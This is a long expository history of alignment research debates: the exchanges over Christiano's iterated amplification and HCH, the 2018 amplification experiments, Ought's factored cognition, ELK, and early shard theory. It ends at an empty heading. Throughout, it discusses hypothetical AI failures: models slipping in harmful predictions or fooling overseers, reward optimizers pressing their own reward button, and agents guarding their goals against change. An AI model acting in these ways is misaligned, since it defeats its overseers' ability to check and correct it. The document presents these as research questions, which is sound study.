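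One such variable was how closely the AI should imitate a person. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as transmit phone signals through the computer's memory chips. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this problem, since its programs would have only the properties that hers have. But exact imitation is very difficult. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator and still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that developers would need a superintelligence before they could start, and that a rougher imitation would lose the protection.

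He recalled one answer to this from Christiano, which was that developers could train a million predictors, compare them with real people and discard any that tried to slip in bad predictions. Yudkowsky objected that this would make the system a million times slower. He roughly estimated that it would also take 14 million samples, each a day of one person's thinking, or more than 38,000 years in total.

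Christiano replied that he largely agreed with the account of the problems, "though not his account of my current beliefs". He did not plan to rely on perfect imitation. He hoped to use informed oversight to catch hidden side effects, and other techniques to find situations where an agent was likely to fail. He had offered the million predictors only as an illustration, when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could possibly solve the problem, and had since become pessimistic about them. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was out of the question, and thought even a tenfold one almost hopeless.

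Some of the inconsistency Yudkowsky found therefore came from combining answers Christiano had given at different times. The updated answers formed a more coherent plan, but it depended on several unsolved problems. Christiano said that if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

The replies inside the text show exactly what Christiano accepted and rejected. Rohin Shah's summary of the exchange for his *Alignment Newsletter*, which a reader copied into the comments, led to a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had objected that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned as a whole. In Shah's summary, Christiano answers that "there is no optimization pressure to be unaligned". Another commenter called this claim wilful blindness and said it was the fundamental reason for not trusting Christiano. Christiano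 replied that he had never made the claim. Removing such pressure was his goal, and the passage Shah was summarising, which was on the same web page as the accusation, includes the words "My goal is to".

### Rice's indexes and Zhu's questions

Issa Rice collected links to the conversations in two lists. *List of discussions between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai* (Rice, 2018), published on 28 February, covered exchanges on subjects from corrigibility to metaethics. *List of discussions between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano* (Rice, 2018) followed on 21 March and put that pair's discussions in chronological order. An index of this kind can't misstate anyone's position, so it left Christiano little to correct, but readers still have to do all the interpreting. It also goes out of date. The first list came out a month before Dai's post of 1 April, so the original version can't have included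 the discussion that won half the prize money.

Zhu interpreted Christiano's agenda in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* and then had Christiano check the interpretation. He arranged the FAQ around questions that had confused him and others, so it addresses mistakes that a straightforward exposition would pass over. For example, he advised readers who pictured HCH as an endless tree of people in boxes to imagine a simple corrigible assistant in each box instead. He also explained that Christiano's goal was limited to building an AI that would help people who were trying to prevent nuclear war or solve philosophy, not one that would do these things itself. Zhu thought people often mistook Christiano's optimism about his agenda for a claim to have solved the alignment problem.

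Zhu noted that he was still confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of a trained agent's thinking, and what that implied about the agent's abilities. He was also somewhat confused about how strong HCH, the version with a shared memory, would accumulate knowledge in practice. Both notes are still in the FAQ, so Christiano's endorsement of it did not clear up either point.

The FAQ also lists the open problems that Christiano considered most important. One was whether people could safely split up every task that matters without in effect building an aligned AI out of "human transistors", meaning people who follow rules without understanding the result. A reader of Yudkowsky's post vaguely remembered that Christiano regarded this as a main open problem, but searched Christiano's posts for ten minutes, found nothing and wrote, "so maybe I made it up". The reader had remembered correctly,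 as Zhu's list shows. Another reader said that the FAQ was what first helped them understand the agenda as a whole, and that it was a major reason they later worked on it.

### From arithmetic to Hessian-free optimization

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a system of this kind could never do. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Some training methods use the curvature of the error as well as its slope. For a network with a million parameters, the full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has a million times a million entries. Hessian-free optimization avoids writing out the table by calculating only how the slope changes along one chosen direction at a time. Yudkowsky picked it because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would explain it to someone without calculus. (He noted that nobody used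 the method any more.)

His imagined workers start out knowing only arithmetic. They are bright enough to understand algebra by evening, but each runs for at most one day in total. They are also not allowed to simply operate a computer step by step to run somebody else's AI.

In weak HCH, workers only ask and answer questions, and every copy starts out knowing only arithmetic. A copy might send back an excellent explanation of calculus, but the person who asked for it has only the rest of the day to learn algebra and then calculus. The tree of workers can still apply rules it already has. A worker who is told that the derivative of xⁿ is n·xⁿ⁻¹ can turn x³ into 3x² without knowing what a derivative is. Inventing new rules is harder. The tree could generate huge numbers of candidate methods and test each one, but a search that powerful might also turn up a candidate that fools the testers.

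Strong HCH gives a more promising answer, because later copies can build on what earlier ones left in the shared memory. In Zhu's version of the question, people who don't know calculus could eventually design a rocket, each acting like an ant in a colony whose overall behaviour no ant understands. Copies in strong HCH also persist after replying, but Yudkowsky's limit of one day in total leaves them no time to study, so all the learning has to be in the memory.

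A commenter, apparently Christiano, suggested how this could work. One person might handle one constraint on a scientific theory and another person a second constraint, while others handle only a label for the theory that satisfies both. The commenter also argued that calculus is a favourable case, because people can divide anything they can formalise. On this view, intuition only helps people reach conclusions faster than they would by formal steps.

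Yudkowsky thought this made matters worse. He compared the system to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows only English follows written rules and produces good answers in Chinese. Even if the room understands Chinese, the person inside can't use it to order the food she likes. If no worker understands Hessian-free optimization, no worker can tell whether the system is using it for good or evil, so their good intentions don't affect the result. Zhu offered the ant colony as the reason strong HCH could succeed, but it is very close to the arrangement Yudkowsky feared. Zhu also lists the ability to run any computation as an advantage of strong HCH, while Langlois won $3,000 for explaining why that ability is dangerous.

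Christiano replied that he had never argued that a whole must be aligned because its parts are. Misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, he said, and he hoped to combine weak agents in a way that added ability but not such pressures. This answers the charge of bad logic but doesn't show how workers would recognise a harmful optimisation that none of them understands. Christiano proposed an experiment on simpler tasks where his intuitions differed from Yudkowsky's. In the comments someone, again apparently Christiano, expected good demonstrations within one or two years. A reader asked two years later whether they had appeared, and was told that they had not, and that progress on easier problems was reasonable but much slower than hoped.

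The length of a worker's life may matter more than the number of workers. One commenter thought that scientists who lived for a week could probably reproduce any human intellectual progress, if catching up with earlier work took them a day or two. They would have at least five days left for new work, while scientists who lived for a day would have none. The same commenter doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could match 100,000 with a week each, despite having about ten thousand times as much total thinking time. Another reader feared that catching up could fill the entire week. Yudkowsky agreed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things. But as he understood the plan, it limited each person to a day, because developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each one took a month.

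### Zhu's two billion years

Zhu tries to make the patient accumulation of small insights more believable with a calculation. Could someone with an IQ of 120, who knows only arithmetic, prove Fermat's last theorem? He supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years. He then supposes that someone 20 points lower needs 100 years for each year of that person's progress, and applies the same rate twice more to get from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120. The total is

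2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years

The multiplication is right, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed rate. A factor of 10 per step gives two million years, and a factor of 1,000 gives two trillion. The starting figure is also doubtful. Zhu supports it by saying that people with IQs below 180 made most mathematical progress, but those people learned from one another, and there were so many of them that two thousand years of history contain far more than 2,000 years of mathematicians' work.

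HCH has no size limit, so it can accommodate any of these totals. Two billion years is about 730 billion days, and a tree with 13 levels and ten subquestions per person contains 1.1 trillion one-day workers. But the calculation assumes a finite rate at every step, which means that a less able person can eventually reproduce any year of a more able person's progress, including the hardest. Zhu says Christiano believes that most people above some threshold of intelligence can eventually reason their way to anything, while chimpanzees can't. If the threshold were an IQ of 130, for example, the last step would have no finite rate and the person with an IQ of 120 would never finish. The calculation therefore illustrates the belief in a threshold but gives no evidence for where it lies.

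It also describes one person who remembers everything for two billion years. Weak HCH has no such person, and each worker can pass on only what fits into an answer that the next one can absorb in a day. Strong HCH comes closer because of its memory, though Zhu was still confused about how this would work in detail.

Yudkowsky offered an opposite intuition in the comments under the FAQ, claiming that a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. This claim is compatible with Zhu's rate, at which two steps of 20 points multiply the time needed by 10,000, so a thousand years at IQ 100 is worth only about five weeks at IQ 140. They disagree over whether any amount of time would be enough.

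### Arguing with an endorsed text

Yudkowsky began his comment by asking how far Christiano endorsed the FAQ. He did not want to put huge amounts of effort into arguing with it until he knew that, or knew he had at least found a plausible point of disagreement. The endorsement at the top of the FAQ is marked as a later addition, so Zhu may have added it in response to the comment, although the FAQ doesn't give a reason.

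He then wrote a long provisional reply anyway, arguing with what he called "the imaginary Paul in my head". He said that training never produces exactly the behaviour developers aim for, only something that mostly fits, with odd exceptions that a powerful optimiser will find. He also thought deference was unnatural for a mind. He compared an AI that stays deferential as it grows more intelligent to one that still believes 51 is prime no matter how much mathematics it learns. Partway through, he predicted that the real Paul would reply that the idea was something else.

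Christiano said he wanted a model that never fails catastrophically, not one that fits human intentions precisely, and that developers could leave a very wide margin around catastrophic behaviour. He suspected that Yudkowsky had misunderstood this hope, but wasn't sure, because Yudkowsky might have been trying to convey a subtle intuition that Christiano had missed.

Christiano's main concerns about corrigibility were whether people could combine agents without introducing new harmful optimisation, and how much bigger a model must be to behave corrigibly on every input. Yudkowsky seemed to him to be asking whether a model trained to be corrigible in one situation would stay corrigible in another. Christiano said he had not seriously discussed relying on that kind of generalisation for more than four years. He first wrote that he didn't care about the question, but later called that statement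 much too strong. So even with a text that Christiano had corrected and approved, Yudkowsky, one of his best-informed critics, was still attacking an approach Christiano had given up.

Another commenter under the FAQ found a gap in the inductive argument that each agent passes its safety on to the next. The argument requires the amplified team to notice if the newly trained agent is malign, but the commenter pointed out that a team might be good at this on average and still fail on the one agent that matters. Christiano replied that the average was over the team's tasks, not over all possible agents. About half of those tasks would be repeated checks of the current agent, so a team that always failed at them would be wrong about half the time and would not be performing well on average.

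The commenter wrote, "I think I'm finally starting to understand your thinking here," and asked which learning theory theorems would supply the guarantee. Christiano didn't expect his approach to get stuck at that point. He said the commenter would probably need the equivalent of a course in learning theory and a good deal of further reading to understand his intuitions in detail, which didn't seem to him worth the time.

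## Whether an official collection settled the matter, 2018 to 2022

Christiano had approved the FAQ, but Zhu had written it. In November 2018 Christiano began publishing his own collection on the AI Alignment Forum as a sequence, the forum's term for a set of posts with a fixed reading order. It included a short summary by Ajeya Cotra. A month earlier, he and two co-authors had released a paper with experiments. Together, the sequence and the paper looked like the canonical statement that the agenda had lacked.

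### The sequence and Cotra's summary

The sequence covers the problem, the intuitions behind the scheme, the scheme itself, the gaps in it and some ideas for filling them. On its index page at LessWrong, Christiano describes his 2017 post on benign model-free RL as the general outline, in which developers can use any algorithms they like. He says the first four posts about the scheme all describe variants of the same idea, and advises readers to concentrate on whichever they find clearest. The four are Cotra's summary, the 2017 post, an account of factored cognition by Andreas Stuhlmüller, and the new paper. Because they differ, a critic who refuted one variant would still have to deal with the other three.

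Christiano also reprinted older posts, which kept their older vocabulary. The sequence includes his January 2016 definition of weak HCH, although Zhu had reported four months before the reprint that Christiano now used "HCH" for the strong form. A commenter on Christiano's preface noticed that the overview did not list the posts on security amplification and meta-execution, which seemed to belong to the sequence.

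LessWrong lists Cotra's summary twice, as a link from March 2018 and as a 30 November post in the sequence. One of the researchers behind recursive reward modelling, a related method, named the summary and the new paper as the clearest expositions of what Christiano was trying to do, but was "not entirely sure" how they fitted into his overall agenda. Armstrong had already based a critique on the March version, which did not mention corrigibility.

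Spoken explanations were simpler still. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (Nguyen, 2020) lists an 80,000 Hours podcast interview among the main resources. In the interview, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that people can't understand. They can approve the design and hope it works, or reject everything they don't understand and give up much of what the AI could do. He proposes giving the human overseer copies of the AI as assistants as it improves, until the human's own role is minimal.

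The explanation takes about a minute and makes the motivation clear. But it leaves out how much of a problem each assistant should see, the question on which Dai, Saunders and Langlois had won their prizes.

### What the 2018 paper tested

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a version in which the AI answers questions. A human expert H receives a question Q, puts a series of subquestions to the current model X and composes an answer A:

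A = H(Q, X(Q₁), …, X(Qₖ))

X then learns to predict the answer A from the question Q alone. To save the expert's time, another model learns to imitate H's decisions and generates the training data. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that H can answer unaided. Once X has learned those, H can use X's answers to tackle slightly harder questions, and X learns from the results.

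In one of the five tasks, a shuffle moves each of 64 items to a new place, and X has to say where an item ends up after k repetitions. For 13 repetitions, H asks X where the item is after 6, asks where an item starting from that place would be after 6 more, and looks up the effect of one last shuffle. X can answer for 6 repetitions because it has already learned to answer for 3. Five such steps take X from 1 repetition to 3, 7, 15, 31 and then 63.

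In every task, H was a program rather than a person. Christiano and colleagues wrote it to split up each question, and they counted the calls to it.

| Task | What X has to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | The place of an item after up to 63 repetitions of a shuffle | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions | 6,000 |
| Union find | The tree to which a point belongs, in a graph of separate trees with 64 points | 20,000 |
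| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern | 10,000 |

For comparison, they trained models directly on correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly, with somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. But it needed far less from the expert. The direct method used tens of millions of correct answers, more than 400 times the largest number of calls in the table.

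The experiments therefore support the claim that a model can learn a skill from a procedure for splitting up problems, without anyone supplying answers to the hard ones. H did receive correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle moves an item. The trained model answers directly and need not follow H's steps, which would be inefficient for a computer to carry out in full.

Christiano and colleagues say that their results provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. They chose problems with computable answers so that they could check the results, although the method is meant for problems without computable answers. They also trained the model X to predict the amplified system's answers, but suspected that many important applications would require a learned reward and reinforcement learning.

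The experiments also didn't test the agenda's main alignment claims, which are that agents stay corrigible through amplification and distillation, and that the overseer notices if one does not. Nobody could have told from a wrong answer about a shuffle whether X was malign or just inaccurate, and H never had to ask X for its reasons. The test questions were also random problems, not inputs that an adversary had designed to make X fail.

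X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and that system was slightly less accurate than X had been on the easier subquestions. Reliability amplification was meant to reverse this build-up of errors. Training still succeeded on these tasks, where a mistake did no harm and H could report some inconsistencies with a question mark. It is much less clear that training would succeed if a single bad answer could corrupt all the later agents.

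Christiano and Amodei, writing for OpenAI, said they had explored the method only in a preliminary way and expected later versions to include feedback from actual humans. The released code came with a warning not to expect it to run, but Saunders and another researcher later adapted it to run. In June 2019 a group of researchers proposed three more machine learning projects, one on high school mathematics, but said they weren't working on any of them.

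### Readers were still confused in 2019 and 2020

In September 2019 Issa Rice, who had indexed Christiano's debates the year before, asked LessWrong readers how the recursive approaches to alignment differed. His list included ALBA, both forms of HCH, iterated amplification, debate, meta-execution, recursive reward modelling, factored cognition and factored evaluation. (In debate, AI systems argue for competing answers and a human judges.) He suggested nine ways the approaches might vary, such as who splits up the questions and what the agents may tell one another.

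A respondent explained that these were different kinds of thing. HCH is an ideal that nobody can build, factored cognition is the hypothesis that strong HCH can solve any task, and meta-execution is a component of other methods. Only iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate were approaches developers might one day use to train an aligned AI. Rice found this very useful, and his follow-up questions led the respondent to withdraw a description of weak HCH that contradicted Zhu's FAQ.

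The same author said that in the canonical form of iterated amplification, the new model imitates the amplified team, and that most explainers described this form. Within about two weeks of Rice's question, Dai published *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019), which included this description as one of the confusions. He wrote that summaries often describe distillation as supervised learning, while Christiano and others working on the method usually have reinforcement learning in mind. But the 2018 paper, which had official standing, had tested supervised learning.

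The difference matters for safety because a model that maximises a reward may find ways to please the overseer without doing what the overseer wants. Dai thought the existing literature omitted this kind of problem for the distillation step, even in a post about designing rewards.

Several entries in his list concern words whose meanings had shifted. Christiano had come to use "alignment" for a narrower problem than other people did, and eventually settled on "intent alignment", meaning that an AI is trying to do what its user wants, whether or not it succeeds. By someone's "preferences" he usually meant what they would want after long reflection, which can differ from what they would say if asked. Dai also considered "corrigible to the user" very misleading, because a deployed AI would serve a mix of the preferences of users, developers and perhaps government agencies.

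Dai wrote the list partly for himself, because he kept falling back into confusions that earlier discussions had cleared up. One commenter still couldn't say why iterated amplification should avoid catastrophe. The reason could be that the process starts from safe human judgement, that corrigible agents correct their own errors, or that developers will find ways to control a model's worst-case behaviour. The commenter had the impression that Yudkowsky had attacked the first argument and Christiano had replied with the last.

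In 2019, Nguyen set out to write an overview that was both accessible and comprehensive, because she thought none existed. She had no background in machine learning and spent about four weeks on it during a summer fellowship. Christiano reviewed the first third to half before she published it in August 2020, and she included his comments in the text.

Some of Christiano's comments narrow the agenda's goal. Nguyen wrote that iterated amplification aims to prevent catastrophic mistakes, and he replied that it aims only to prevent intentional catastrophic actions. Others make the goal more ambitious, such as his hope that developers would use the method whenever they trained a system with deep learning. She had imagined a single self-improving system. Nguyen also took from his April 2018 writing the claim that corrigibility implies intent alignment. He commented, "I don't really think this is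 true (though I may well have said it)."

A moderator found this format more useful than a correct account, because readers could compare a natural misreading with Christiano's reply. The comments stop before Nguyen reaches HCH, reliability, security and the ways the agenda could fail, which are the sections where Christiano's corrections would be most useful to a critic. Nguyen later warned readers not to assume that Christiano had checked those sections.

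In the comments underneath, a reader questioned Nguyen's account of what amplification is for. Nguyen had written that amplification makes the system more capable, while distillation lets it run with less computation. The reader, who had discussed the matter with Rohin Shah, thought amplification was also meant to save computation, because a new model learns faster from an amplified team than from people alone. Otherwise, the reader asked, why not just imitate humans? The 2018 paper has some evidence for each view. Christiano and colleagues say amplification is for tasks that an expert can split up but can't solve, which supports Nguyen's view that it adds ability. But their model also learned from far fewer expert decisions than direct training would have required.

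Readers disputed even the abbreviation. When Nguyen wrote that IDA "stands for Iterated Amplification", they objected that this left the D unexplained. She replied that Christiano's sequence used the shorter name but many people called the agenda IDA. One reader wanted to keep "distillation" in the name because it answers an obvious objection, that splitting up every task would make a deployed AI too slow. A distilled model has learned to do the tasks without splitting them up.

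### A framework wide enough to include its rivals

When someone asked how recursive reward modelling related to Christiano's agenda, one of its developers described amplification as a broad framework that included debate, factored cognition and AlphaGo, and added, "It's not obvious to me what isn't". Christiano replied that iterated amplification is "a very general framework" with two parts. One procedure makes an agent more capable, and the other uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent. The output of each is the input to the other. Recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of the next AI, fits this description, although its developers reached it mostly independently. Debate does not fit, but he expected either both approaches to work or neither.

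The sources differ even on whether amplification needs a human. Cotra had called it "an interactive process directed by human decisions", and the 2018 paper says the human must be involved because nothing else defines the goal. In his reply, Christiano said that the human isn't really an essential part, and that developers might instead start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning. The statements are compatible if the paper describes one version of amplification and the reply describes the whole family of versions.

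A critic can't refute a family of training procedures just by showing that one member fails. A proof that no tree of people could invent calculus would be a serious problem for methods that approximate HCH. But as a participant in another forum exchange pointed out, an amplification procedure that simply gives an agent more facts looks nothing like HCH, so the proof wouldn't apply to it.

Christiano's reply does contain claims that could be false. He hoped that amplification preserves alignment or some similar property, that distillation preserves it if the expert is smart enough, and that amplification produces experts that smart. A critic could choose a specific procedure and look for a case where one of these hopes fails. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) takes a similar approach. It assesses each proposal separately on the safety of its training objective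 (outer alignment), on whether the trained model would pursue that objective (inner alignment), and on two kinds of competitiveness with other AI.

Nguyen suggested a standard for judging whether the agenda as a whole had failed. Amplification and distillation could be placeholders for any methods, she wrote, but Christiano's contribution was to say which methods might be safe and why. If those methods failed and did not lead to replacements, the agenda would lose most or all of its value, even if some other system with the same structure proved safe. This standard is reasonable, though it appears in a footnote to the half of her text that Christiano did not review.

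He described the concept as mainly a tool for analysis and said he had not meant to claim the area as his own. The concept split the problem into two that looked easier, although he expected one of them to contain almost all the difficulty. He also thought he had probably been naive to expect that introducing such a broad concept would not affect who got credit for the ideas it covered.

### Ought's attempts at factored cognition

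Ought studied whether people could solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces. In 2019, Nguyen described Ought as trying to find out empirically how powerful factored cognition with real humans could become. Ought's researchers emphasised subproblems that a worker could finish quickly. They wanted to test amplification with people before AI systems could do the same work.

*Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a later forum question that received no replies, says that Ought's attempts at factored cognition failed, that Ought is now largely inactive, and that many people have become pessimistic about the hypothesis. It mentions no particular task or score, so it is evidence of Ought's reputation more than of what Ought's workers could do. The author also doubts that the failure counts against iterated amplification, which doesn't require every subproblem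 to be quick.

The 2018 paper supports that doubt. Christiano and colleagues assume only that several copies of a model, with a human coordinating them, do better than one copy. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so the task need not divide into parallel parts. People could fail to solve a hard problem in short sessions and still meet the paper's much lower standard. Nguyen added that AI systems might manage kinds of factored cognition that humans can't, although she thought it would be extremely hard to design such a system.

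On the other side, Nguyen pointed out that splitting up tasks was the only form of amplification anyone had proposed as both safe and free of a low ceiling on ability. Keeping the pieces small was also meant to protect overseers from harmful inputs. If people can't do useful work in small pieces, developers can give each overseer more to read, but they then need another defence against those inputs. If the forum verdict is fair, Ought's failure is therefore strong evidence against the version with small inputs and weak evidence against the rest.

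### Christiano moves to eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano replied under the preface some time after March 2021, still calling iterated amplification "a plausible algorithm" for training superhuman systems. But he said nobody had really fleshed it out and the existing versions were unsatisfactory in some way. He also thought models trained this way would have limited capabilities. The tree of subquestions behind an answer could be arbitrarily large compared with the overseer, but its size now seemed to depend on how capable the models were. He had discussed some of these difficulties before 2018, when it wasn't clear whether they called for a fundamental change or a few adjustments.

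They led him to imitative generalization, which he saw as continuous with the earlier method. It rested on very similar assumptions, and HCH limited its capabilities in basically the same way. It didn't handle every case either, so he and his colleagues were concentrating on the hardest ones and would soon write about them.

Their next focus was eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, the problem of getting a model to report information it has even when people can't check the answer. LessWrong lists an August 2022 post titled *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*. So at least one reader thought the ELK report contained a case where the old proposal fails, and was surprised by it.

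In the same reply Christiano said that recursive reward modelling, which he had earlier placed inside the iterated amplification framework, was "using a different research paradigm". He was now classifying it by research method rather than by the structure of the training. People could already describe situations in which recursive reward modelling would break down, but these might arise only long after AI had transformed the world. Many researchers would accept that risk and test the method in practice. Christiano preferred to look for any case in which an algorithm goes badly, and treated a single convincing counterexample as a reason to move on.

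In the Alignment Forum's copy of the thread, someone replied that they believed Christiano was writing new posts about his current approach. They planned to ask him, when they next ran into each other, how best to update the sequence.

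## Shard theory as its authors posted it in 2022

Christiano's sequence collected posts that were mostly years old, but shard theory had a sequence almost from the start. Pope set it up on 14 July 2022, seven weeks before he and Turner published their main statement of the theory. The sequence's credits on LessWrong name Charles Foster and Logan Smith as well as the two founders. The theory then came out in parts, and other people began to explain and criticise it before the founders had finished.

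### The genome and the reward signal

Turner posted *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* on 7 July. A genome can wire up a circuit that responds to sugar, because the nerves from the taste buds always arrive in the same place. It can't easily do this for the thought of a friend, because each brain learns that concept from experience and stores it in its own way. So if people come to care about their friends, it has to be through learning.

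On 25 July Turner turned to artificial agents with *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), which disputes the common assumption that a very capable agent trained with reinforcement learning will want reward. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would press its own reward button and leave the trash on the floor.

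His argument starts from what reward does during training. In the policy-gradient update from the example of the mouse in the maze,

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

the reward R is only a multiplier, so an agent can learn from reward without wanting it.

Suppose a robot decides whether to grab something by adding up two signals. The signal x₁ is 1 if it sees trash, x₂ is 1 if the wall is blue, and the probability of grabbing is

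p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

The weights start at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, so the wall's colour makes no difference. In a blue room with trash, the robot grabs with probability 0.88. If it does so and earns a reward of 1, with α = 1, the formula raises both weights by 1 − p, or 0.12. The trash signal now has more influence, as Turner's argument requires, but the blue wall has gained some too, although it did not affect the decision.

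Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. On 15 November 2022 he withdrew this as "not true in general". The edited post claims only that training uses reward to make certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The formula supports this weaker claim but doesn't determine which of the available signals the robot will follow. Further training can separate the signals. If the robot grabs at nothing in a blue room without trash and gets a reward of −1, the blue-wall weight falls by 0.47 and the trash weight doesn't change.

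The formula would strengthen a thought about reward like any other signal, so Turner's prediction depends on the order in which an agent learns things. He expected a robot to think about trash and rooms long before it understood its own training, so thoughts about trash would be strengthened first. By the time the robot understood the reward button, it would foresee that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that no longer cleaned up, and it would leave the button alone. He thought capable agents would probably also value reward to some extent, but not as their main motive, and he held this view only weakly.

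Mathematicians have proved that training with some algorithms ends in a policy that maximises reward. Value iteration, for example, stores an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes value back to neighbouring states. If each step reduces the value by 1%, a reward of 1,000 that lies 100 steps away is worth 366 at the starting point, and the agent sets off towards it. Turner answered that such an algorithm would force a person to cross the world for cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. Real learners don't explore as thoroughly as such an algorithm does, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

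Others argued that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. So selection for reward doesn't show that an agent will seek reward, but Turner's reply also gives no reason to expect the agent to care about the task.

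In September 2023 Turner added a note that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. But a later passage, still in the post, says he thinks the main lessons apply to the general case. A counterexample from another kind of training could therefore refute the post or fall outside its scope, depending on which passage Turner would now defend.

### Udell's overview

David Udell posted the first description of the whole theory, *Shard Theory: An Overview*, on LessWrong on 11 August, more than three weeks before the founders' main post. He was then a member of Team Shard, a group in the SERI MATS research training programme. Pope and Turner gave him feedback, but he took responsibility for all mistakes.

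Udell presented shard theory as a research programme on how rewards determine the values that humans and machines learn. His example was a baby's first lollipop. Sugar triggers an inborn circuit, which strengthens whatever the brain was doing differently in the preceding half-minute or so. Many things were going on then, so the baby comes to value many rough stand-ins for sugar, such as bright red discs. Udell concluded that it isn't hard to give a simple agent a particular value. Developers only need to make sure that the value contributes to reward during training, although the agent will also pick up plenty of others.

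In his account, shards later become clever enough to negotiate with one another. He described a student who turns down the best law school because she fears it would make her more selfish. Her other shards foresee that the school would strengthen her selfish shard, so they steer her away while they still can. A commenter pointed out that any agent with foresight would protect its current goals this way, whether or not its goals consisted of negotiating parts. The example therefore doesn't show that shards negotiate, though it is evidence against the idea that people simply seek reward.

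Udell acknowledged that he couldn't explain some things. For example, people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, but a fixed inborn circuit shouldn't improve. He thought such puzzles might falsify the theory and that the whole attempt would probably fail.

The commenter who questioned the law school example also objected to the phrase "if shard theory is true", because a research programme can't be true or false, and asked for separate hypotheses. Evidently it was Udell who replied, admitting that the phrasing was sloppy and suggesting "If shard theory is the right basic outlook on RL agents" instead. The revised claim is still hard to test, because one failed prediction need not refute an outlook.

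### From juice to a shard

Turner and Pope published *The shard theory of human values* on 4 September. They made three assumptions about the brain:

1. The cortex starts out more or less random in its local wiring, so people learn most of what it does.
2. The brain learns by predicting its own sensory input. In machine learning this is called self-supervised learning, and it gives the brain a model of the world.
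3. The brain also does reinforcement learning, with reward circuits that the genome specifies.

The main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. He waves his arms more or less at random and gets some juice into his mouth. The taste of sugar sets off an inborn reward circuit. His brain then has to work out which of its recent activity led to the reward, a process called credit assignment. It strengthens, for example, the computation that moved his arm towards a pouch in the middle of his view. Next time he sees a pouch there, he is more likely to reach for it.

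So far this is little more than a reflex, and it fails as soon as the pouch is out of sight. Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict what he will see, and he comes to represent the pouch as an object that still exists when it is behind him. Sometimes he turns round, finds the juice and drinks it. Credit assignment now strengthens computations that respond to the concept of juice in his world model, rather than to a patch of colour in front of him. His juice shard is the collection of computations that these similar rewards build up.

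Later the baby can compare plans before he moves. His world model predicts where each plan leads, and the juice shard makes him more likely to choose plans that end in juice. Turner and Pope called this bidding. Suppose the juice shard adds 3 points to crawling to the kitchen, while another shard adds 2 points to staying with his toys. He goes to the kitchen if something has brought juice to mind, and otherwise he stays. The shard bids for juice and not for reward because his world model represented juice when the rewards came.

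CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, applies the same steps to friendship. A friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This example requires more than the one about juice, because an inborn circuit would need some simple way to recognise a smile, whereas sugar reaches the taste buds directly.

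Turner and Pope also wanted "shard theory" to mean only this account of human values. Other people had been using the name for lessons about AI that might follow from the account, and they suggested calling those lessons "insights from shard theory" instead. Under the narrower definition, a critic could refute a training plan based on those insights without refuting shard theory.

It came too late to control how people used the name. Udell had already defined shard theory as a programme covering both humans and machines, and had published *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* on 25 August. LessWrong currently defines shard theory as an alignment research programme, following the broader use. Turner himself listed "Is the shard theory picture broadly appropriate?" among the open questions of a plan for training an AI. By January 2023, three other people had written their own breakdowns of what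 the name covered.

### Kwa and the first alignment plan

Udell had sketched in his overview how the theory might help with alignment. If developers instil some human values among many alien ones, the human-value shards will become "our representatives on the inside" and bargain for what people care about. He argued that partial success would count because even a small share of the future would be worth a great deal.

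Thomas Kwa posted *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* on 27 September, nine days before Turner published his own plan, so Kwa was probably responding to Udell's. The title limits his criticism to a plan, and the failure of a plan for training AI could not show that Turner and Pope were wrong about how children acquire values. LessWrong lists two comments on Kwa's post, 19 on Soares's later critique and 63 on Miller's.

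Readers of the overview had already found one way such a plan could fail. An AI might make itself more coherent by deleting some of its desires, as people try to rid themselves of a taste for junk food, and it might delete the desire for human flourishing. Someone replied that developers could shape how shards interact the same way they shape the shards, by choosing what to reward. The critic agreed in principle but thought this would be harder in practice. Developers can guess what an AI is thinking about when it is looking at an object and reward it accordingly, but they would need very good tools for reading its thoughts to do this when it is reflecting on its own preferences.

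### Turner's diamond plan

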